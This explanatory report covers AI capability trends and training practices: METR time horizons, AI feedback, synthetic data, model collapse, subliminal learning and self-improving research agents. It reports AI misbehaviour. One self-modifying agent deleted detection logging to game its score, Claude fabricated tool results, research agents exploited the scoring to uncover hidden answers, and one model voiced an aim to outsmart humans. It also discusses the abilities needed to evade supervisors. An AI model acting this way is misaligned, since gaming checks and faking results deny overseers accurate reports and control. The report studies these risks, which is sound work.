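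Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Their evaluation designs have improved, though, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

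The difference probably arises because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily score each attempt, as it can with code and calculations. Judging whether a new research direction was a good choice takes longer. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to checkable work, and METR has no comparable growth rate for work that requires judgment.

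### Errors in the human times

Every horizon depends on the human completion times used to calculate it, and these may be too long or too short. METR's contractors start each task without the background an employee would have, such as earlier conversations or familiarity with the code. METR says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in a normal job, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. But METR also leaves out the times of people who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.

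ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to see how much such errors matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 12 hours could be about 5 or about 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

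If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the completion times recorded for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

The shortage of long tasks causes random error and could also let companies inflate their results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests in which entrants break into a practice system. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, without making it better at long tasks in general. METR has since increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also keeps some tasks private, which prevents training on those exact problems but not on similar ones.

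### Whether every doubling is the same size

A straight line on METR's chart suggests steady progress only if each doubling of task length is about as hard as the one before. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together from which students answer which questions correctly. In METR's formula, difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead, and their version better predicted successes and failures in data they had held back from the fit.

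The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons are like climbing grades in that the steps between them need not be the same size.

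This affects the apparent speed-up since 2023. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, which is about four doublings. Three of them fall in the flat region, so part of that growth may reflect the tasks more than the models. The flat region cannot explain the following year's rise from 1 hour to about 12 for Opus 4.6, because all of it was above 30 minutes. That rise means a doubling every three to four months. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would mean a doubling about every five months, still faster than the original seven. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason not to read the doubling time as a constant rate of progress in ability.

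### Tidy tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. They state clearly what to do and how a program will judge it, which few jobs do. In its first paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In defence of the trend, METR points to similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

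New records from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such records from OpenAI and Google with the predictions of METR's trend. He finds that the predicted horizons at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he puts the predicted 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

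Naam's large multiples depend on horizons that METR never measured. He estimates these by using METR's data to convert models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Requiring 80% success also makes the result sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, an objection he discusses. If a quarter of the tasks that employees assign were impossible for reasons such as missing information, a model that did everything else perfectly would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. So the true ratio could be much smaller than 133.

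It is harder to doubt that there is a substantial difference, because OpenAI reports one for its own models and independent tests agree. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for employees. An agent with a time horizon of a working week therefore cannot necessarily do an employee's job for a week.

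### Difficulty is not time without supervision

The hours in a "12-hour horizon" measure how difficult a task is by how long it would take a person. METR explicitly says they don't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. An agent can also run for much longer on easy work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, however long the agent spent on them. The overnight run at Nuro lasted seven hours, but the length of the run alone doesn't show how hard the work was.

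METR gives every model the same freedom inside a test environment, so the test doesn't measure how much autonomy companies choose to allow. Longer horizons may influence that choice, since a company has little reason to leave an agent alone on tasks it usually fails.

They also affect how much checking the work needs. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks at its 50% horizon. About 50 of the results will be wrong, and unless there is a quick way to identify them, people have to check all 100. If the horizon then doubles and the company assigns tasks twice as long, the failure rate stays the same, but each failed task contains twice as much work. Automatic tests can identify the failures in much software work, where horizons are longest. In work that calls for judgment, the models are weaker and checking takes more effort.

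A short horizon is better evidence of safety than a long one is of danger. In late 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR used this estimate as part of its case that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive outside human control. A model that fails most day-long tasks probably can't do either. A long horizon removes that reassurance, but it is only weak evidence that oversight is failing.

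The suite does not test some of the abilities most relevant to escaping control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent trying to evade its supervisors would need all three, and a horizon measured on software tasks could keep doubling without showing whether it had them.

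## Experiments with AI feedback and synthetic training data

A time horizon describes a finished model, while other indicators describe how developers made it and how much of the training came from people. The two practices that attract the most attention are reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and training on synthetic data. Each can remove a step where a person used to check the work. Researchers have tested both in controlled experiments, mostly on small models, so there is good evidence about what goes wrong when people are less involved and what prevents it.

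### How a model learns from another model's judgement

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically needs people to make tens of thousands of comparisons between answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to see how far they could reduce this number. For harmful behaviour, they replaced the human comparisons with about ten principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution.

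They began by having a model correct itself. They gave a model trained only to be helpful a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and it often complied. They then prompted it to criticise its answer under one of the principles and to rewrite it. After repeating this several times with different principles, they trained the model on the final rewrites. The RLAIF stage came next, in four steps:

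1. The model produces two answers to the same request.
2. A judge model receives the request, both answers and a principle, and estimates the probability that each answer is the better one.
3. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, which takes a single answer and returns a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

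The second and third steps need some care, because a judge model may favour an answer merely for its position. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, therefore ran each comparison twice with the order reversed and averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. The label for that pair is 60%. Training then pushes the reward model's scores, r, towards values that satisfy

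e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 0.6

This holds when A scores about 0.41 more than B, since ln(0.6 / 0.4) is about 0.41. Over thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect what the judge tends to prefer, including preferences nobody intended.

In the original experiment, people still wrote the principles, supplied the comparisons for helpfulness and judged the finished models. Bai and colleagues hoped AI supervision would let people concentrate on a small amount of good, readable guidance. They wrote that it would keep working as models improve only if the supervising model became more capable along with the model it supervises and stayed aligned with people's goals. They also warned that the method automates decisions further and may obscure them.

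A year later, Lee and colleagues directly compared AI feedback with human feedback on otherwise identical training, which the earlier paper had not done. For summaries, human raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 73%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. Raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

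The judge in those comparisons was much larger than the model being trained, so the gain could have come from knowledge transferred from the stronger model. Lee and colleagues also tested a judge of the same size, and raters still preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time. In one test on helpful conversation, the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of its training. It scored answers directly, without a separate reward model, and raters preferred the trained model 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve using its own feedback, at least once and on short tasks. Human raters were needed to confirm the improvement because training can raise the judge's scores without making the answers better.

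### Rubrics and company practice since 2025

AI feedback has since spread beyond choosing between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces its growth from cheap preference labels to automated evaluation and then to rewards based on rubrics. A rubric is a marking scheme for a particular request, which for a medical question might award points for naming the likely cause and advising when to see a doctor. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check. According to *Focal Reward* (2026), AI judges that apply rubrics are a common part of modern training.

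Models can write the rubrics too. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model wrote three to five criteria for each of 2,560 requests, and a second model scored the answers against them. The second model also graded the answers on the benchmarks used to measure the result. If it overrates long, confident answers, for example, training could exploit that bias, and benchmark scores would rise even if the answers were no better.

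*Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on AI-written rubrics for 1,204 health questions, then tested it on 500 others using rubrics in which experts had set out what a good answer should contain. One model scored the answers in both training and testing, so a flaw in how it interpreted rubrics could affect both stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its reward model on the median score from several leading models, which limits the influence of any one model's mistake but not of a mistake they share.

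Company documents confirm that such inputs are normal but give few details. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the models, lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources. It also describes later training meant to align the model's behaviour with the values in a constitution. Paid workers still choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that the company used synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market. It gives the size of the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces) but does not give the synthetic share.

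### Models that mark their own work

Developers can go further and have a model judge its own answers throughout training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model answered requests and scored its answers, the researchers trained it on the preferences those scores implied, and the improved model judged the next round. After three rounds, it had become better at judging and beat several well-known systems of the time, including Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, on a public leaderboard of instruction following.

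They argued for the method because human judgement may limit how good a model can become, but the model's own judgement may be a lower limit. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, where an answer can be fluent and wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that when a judge stops improving, its feedback becomes less useful and reward hacking becomes more likely. One response, meta-rewarding, has the model judge its own judgements as well. This may make the judge more consistent, but it adds no new information about whether an answer is true.

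### Models that invent their own problems

A computer can supply that information when the problems are programs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model both propose and solve problems, with none written by humans. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input and the output it produces. The solver sees part of this and must work out the output, an input that would produce it, or a program that fits several examples.

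For the first two kinds of problem, the proposer writes a program and an input after seeing some of its earlier problems, with an instruction to make something different. The training system runs the program. It rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its actual output becomes the reference for checking the solver's work. The solver earns its reward for correct answers, while the proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

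proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds on two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. If it succeeds on six, the reward is 0.25, and if it succeeds on all or none, the reward is zero. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for problems the solver can solve but usually fails.

Training a small coding model this way raised its average coding score from 56.6 to 61.6 and its average in mathematics from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had practised only on programs. Its combined average beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points. "Zero data" refers only to this stage, because the model had already had ordinary pre-training. Much of the benefit seems to have come from practice with a reliable checker. In a test on a general-purpose model, the combined average rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method and to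 45.4 when the researchers did not train the proposer.

Python checks only the answers, not the reasoning that leads to them. When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model, the model produced a passage about aiming to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that the method still needs oversight. One strange passage from a small model that could not act on it is weak evidence of danger, but it shows that a training loop can score well on every measure its designers chose while producing text they would want to know about.

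Later systems use other outside checks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to agents: the proposer explores a simulated environment, builds multi-step tasks, and records checkpoints that software can verify. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, its larger agent scored 59.67, compared with 62.65 for training on human-written tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) covers mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its proposer could learn to copy the example problems it saw, until the researchers rewarded novelty. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes proposers that drift towards needlessly complicated problems, which earn them rewards but teach the solver little, so progress levels off. Problems can become useless in this way even when every answer is checked correctly.

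Most of this research stays within code and mathematics, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out, because that is where automatic checks exist.

### Taking the outside check away

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a loop depends on its check. Their model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. The researchers could use Python both to keep faulty programs out of the training material and to score the predictions. When they did not use it for scoring, they rewarded each of the model's 16 attempts at a problem according to how many of the others matched it. Before training, the model's predictions were right about 14% of the time.

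| Python filters the problems | How answers earn rewards | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Python checks them | 71% |
| Yes | Agreement among attempts | 67% |
| No | Python checks them | under 1% |
| No | Agreement among attempts | under 1% |

The filter kept training stable even when nothing checked the answers. Without it, accurate scoring did not help, because the training material filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, leaving no stable right answer to learn. When the researchers removed both the filter and accurate scoring, all 16 attempts converged on the same wrong answer and earned full marks. Within about 200 training steps, the model's reward was near its maximum and its accuracy was near zero. In a second, artificial programming language that allows no ambiguous outputs, only the runs that rewarded agreement collapsed.

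Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the faulty programs through. With 5% let through, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 during training. With 40%, accuracy on the task had collapsed, but the average score across several tests still looked roughly normal. A developer who watched only rewards and average scores would have learned of the failure late. These are small experiments on one kind of task, and a large company would probably notice if a model could no longer predict what a program prints. It might take longer to notice the same failure in work such as strategic advice, which has no filter or quick test.

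### Model collapse

A different problem arises when models learn to imitate the output of earlier models, with or without rewards. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named it model collapse, and in 2024 they showed that models trained on successive generations of generated data stop reflecting the original data accurately. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) divides their result into two phases: first errors accumulate and the model drifts away from the real data, and later rare events disappear permanently.

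Sampling causes models trained on synthetic data to lose rare events. Suppose an idiom appears in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the idiom appears in none of them. In that case the successor can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the line. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the end point as a repetitive model that produces only the most likely text, and the standard remedy as keeping real human data in the training mix.

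Experiments support that remedy. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, noted that earlier studies mostly discarded the old data at each round, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set, and trained a fresh model on those stories. When new stories replaced old ones, errors grew with every round, and by the eighth round a model produced the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping the starting material prevented errors from building up even though that material was itself synthetic.

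They also proved the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model learns from T real data points with d input variables and noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from outputs that the previous model generated, with fresh noise added. If c is the first model's expected error, then after n rounds

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

error with replacement = c × n

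error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below c × π²/6

Replacing the data each round adds the full effect of the noise every time. When data accumulates instead, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fitted line 1/i as much. The error depends on the square of that shift, so the batch's contribution is scaled by 1/i². These factors sum to less than π²/6, or about 1.645, for any number of rounds.

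With 111 data points, 10 input variables and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 10/100, or 0.1. By round ten it grows to 1.0 with replacement but only 0.155 with accumulation, even though nine-tenths of the accumulated data is synthetic by then. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column shows a control that Gerstgrasser and colleagues use, in which the synthetic set grows each round but still replaces the older data.

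| Round | Replace old data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data slows the growth in error but doesn't stop it. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the same limit to a large family of standard statistical models.

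Synthetic data can still do harm when the error is limited. In the experiment with images of faces, errors still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses gradually disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites results in which accumulation left the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a stronger objection, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) takes that result to mean that developers may need to add fresh real data at every round.

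Much of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while the 0.1% result concerns a model that stops benefiting from more data, so both results can hold for the same model. Neither analysis covers the selection that developers apply in practice. The regression model learns from everything its predecessor generates, whereas a loop like Absolute Zero discards programs that fail, and each rejection adds information from outside the model.

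When AI systems train each other, a company can avoid the worst of model collapse, the decline expected in a loop cut off from the world, by keeping its old data and running automatic filters. Neither step requires a person to look at what the new data contains. Model collapse is sometimes offered as a reason not to worry about such systems, but it is reassuring only about carelessly designed loops. Healthy test scores show that something is keeping the loop from degrading, but they don't show whether anyone is supervising it.

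### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a person who read all of the synthetic data might miss a trait that it passes on to the model trained on it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the procedure described by Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on the remaining responses, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats far more often than it did before training. In the standard version, the teacher and student start from the same base model (*Mechanist*, 2026).

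The same channel that carries a harmless fondness for cats might also carry a tendency to deceive, and no filter that looks for suspicious content would find it in a list of numbers. How much this matters depends on how general the effect is, and Nief and colleagues think it is fragile. They link it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. The effect was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on context. At the best rank for wolves, a student model named wolves 50.4% of the time when training and testing used the same opening instruction, up from 8.9% before training. When the test left out that instruction, the figure was 12.9%.

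*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new kinds of training task it tested, though unevenly. In summarising, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also offers a method for detecting and blocking the transfer. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but identifies one model, Ministral, that shows no effect, which suggests that developers may be able to avoid it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found clusters of similar traits within which a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a related one, so a developer who tests the student only for the teacher's exact trait may miss the change.

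Researchers dispute the add-on explanation. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), another group also found the effect only in this kind of training but regards that as a clue to how the effect works rather than a sign that it is spurious. Cloud and colleagues saw it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Nobody has settled whether traits pass this way in the full-scale training of a leading model. The question matters because companies train new models on the output of their own unreleased ones, which is similar to the experimental set-up. Until it is settled, reading the training data cannot replace testing the resulting model.

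### How much these practices reveal

An announcement that a company trains on AI feedback or synthetic data is now almost useless as a warning sign. Careful and careless developers both do it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Constitutional AI, for example, was partly an attempt to improve oversight by replacing tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to understand as a whole, with a list of principles that anyone can read.

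A more informative indicator would be the share of training input that a person, or a check independent of the model, had examined, and whether that share was falling. The training loops in these experiments differ most on this point. Absolute Zero uses no human-written problems but tests each problem by running it, while MatrixReward starts from existing requests but leaves the criteria, the scores and the final marks to models. A measure of human involvement alone would rank the two wrongly, so a useful measure would record separately who or what supplied the tasks, scored the answers and tested the result.

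People need not recheck a large share of the AI judgements. Suppose a developer uses a million AI judgements and people recheck a random 2,000 of them (0.2%). If they disagree with 200, the AI judge's overall rate of disagreement with people is about 10%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. Statistical methods can then use the small human sample to correct the large AI one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, includes this approach among recent work. But a sample of 2,000 would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 judgements, and such a fault would become more common if a model learned to exploit it.

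Outsiders cannot work out these shares. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of model collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is synthetic. Developers would have to supply the figures, since they can record where each batch came from and who checked it when they make it. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 confirms that the training data includes synthetic data, but gives neither the amount nor the proportion that anyone examined.

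## Experiments with agents that improve themselves or run research

In loops like Absolute Zero, a model supplies its own practice problems, but people write the procedure that trains it. In other experiments, AI also does some of the design work. An agent may rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. A model may learn how to update its own weights. Or agents may do research that people use to build later models. Researchers call all of these "recursive self-improvement", although rewriting the scaffold doesn't change the model itself.

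### Agents that rewrite their own software

A Gödel machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that changes its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change instead. They started with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated a cycle:

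1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers and agents with few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts tasks from a coding benchmark, starting with ten and going on to more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

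After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. The new features included editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and trying several solutions before choosing one. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, which is why the archive keeps weaker agents. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents.

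Picking the top scorer from dozens of agents rewards luck as well as skill, but the gains carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a second coding benchmark not used in its development, against 14.2% for the original. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the new scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) argues that a fair test also needs a fixed budget for every agent. Trying several solutions per task uses more computing power, which may account for some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain.

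The researchers chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for running the archive, and the agents could not edit those rules. They chose coding partly because an agent that codes better should also be better at editing itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that getting better at a task such as writing poetry would not have this effect, and lets agents also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites the argument that most current systems are too rigid because people hard-code that procedure.

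Zhang and colleagues also used their system to try to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude, which in long sessions sometimes wrote out fake tool use, including the results of tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code log markers whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating tool use. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications, but it had done so by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then found nothing, and the fault remained. Another agent reached 1.67 without gaming the measure. Choosing by score alone would have favored the agent that cheated, but the archive contained every code change, so the researchers could see what had happened. This gaming occurred even though they had hidden the detection code from the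 agents, and it was more common when the agents could see that code.

Newer systems often make most of their progress early. *The Trinity* (2026) keeps the model fixed and refines the agent's components around it over four rounds. The agent's average score rose from 39.1 to 73.2 on the benchmarks it practised on and from 42.1 to 64.1 on others. About 70% of each gain came in the first round.

Apparent plateaus need checking, though. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found no change in 80–95% of the steps from one round to the next. But the loop stopped working on a task once the agent had solved it, and filled in perfect scores for the remaining rounds. Without those rounds, the share was 13–21% for the stronger of two Claude models and 52–59% for the weaker. The researchers' scoring program also had faults, and at first it failed 23 of 50 solutions known to be correct.

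### Models that retrain themselves

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model to write its own training material. Their method, SEAL, has the model read a passage and write a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from it. A short round of training on that text changes the model's weights, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to the best answers.

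A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone. Adding its own notes to the training material raised this to 39.7%, and learning to write better notes raised it to 47.0%. Using notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, instead gave 46.3%. In both loops, the score came from questions with known answers that the researchers supplied.

SEAL overtook GPT-4.1's notes after two rounds of reinforcement learning, but later rounds added little. As the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and examining an updated model. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the tests were run one at a time.

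A 2026 result is much larger. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) tracked Qwen3-14B on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Training step | Average accuracy | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 3,548 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6% | 7,463 |
| 30 | 66.4% | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 20,050 |

Accuracy tripled by step 30, then fell slightly while the answers kept getting longer. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, which means every later use of the model takes more compute.

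Whether progress lasts depends partly on which updates a self-improvement loop keeps. In R-Zero, an earlier method, every updated model becomes the starting point for the next round, even if the update made it worse. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's mathematics scores, averaged over four base models, peaked at round eight and then slipped. Their own system tests each updated model on fresh questions and keeps the old one unless the new one does better. It was still improving at round ten, with a total gain of 5.7 points.

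### AI research that feeds the next model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the most promising ones. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system produced recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another result sped up a key calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%.

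Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, that saving helps build AlphaEvolve's successor, but the effect is small. The two percentages imply that the calculation takes up only about a twentieth of training time. If each generation of models contributed one such saving and nothing else, halving the training time would take about 69 generations.

Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The system also took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. Google selected these successes, so they don't show how often the system fails. Google put one of the system's circuit designs into its next chips, although its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls the design counterintuitive. Engineers can verify that a circuit gives the right results even if they would never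 have thought of it, but few research decisions allow such a clear check.

People also do a lot of work around the automated search. Google used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers built the test environment, investigated why results on held-back data lagged behind the optimised score, and ran the search again.

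Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a study published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on a safety problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings, and an automatic score measured their success:

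performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would bring the student to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. In five more days, the agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The researchers chose the problem and the score, and gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly.

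The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden correct answers. When the researchers fixed these loopholes, the agents found new ones.

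Results on other problems are therefore more informative than the 97%. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to figures quoted in Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter. Another leading method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied it poorly, but also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

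In a later experiment, in conditions closer to production, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the behaviour of a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the company's alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

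In the same project, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception in a small model, while proposals from six safety researchers closed 20% on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), which is a minimum because the monitor may have missed some.

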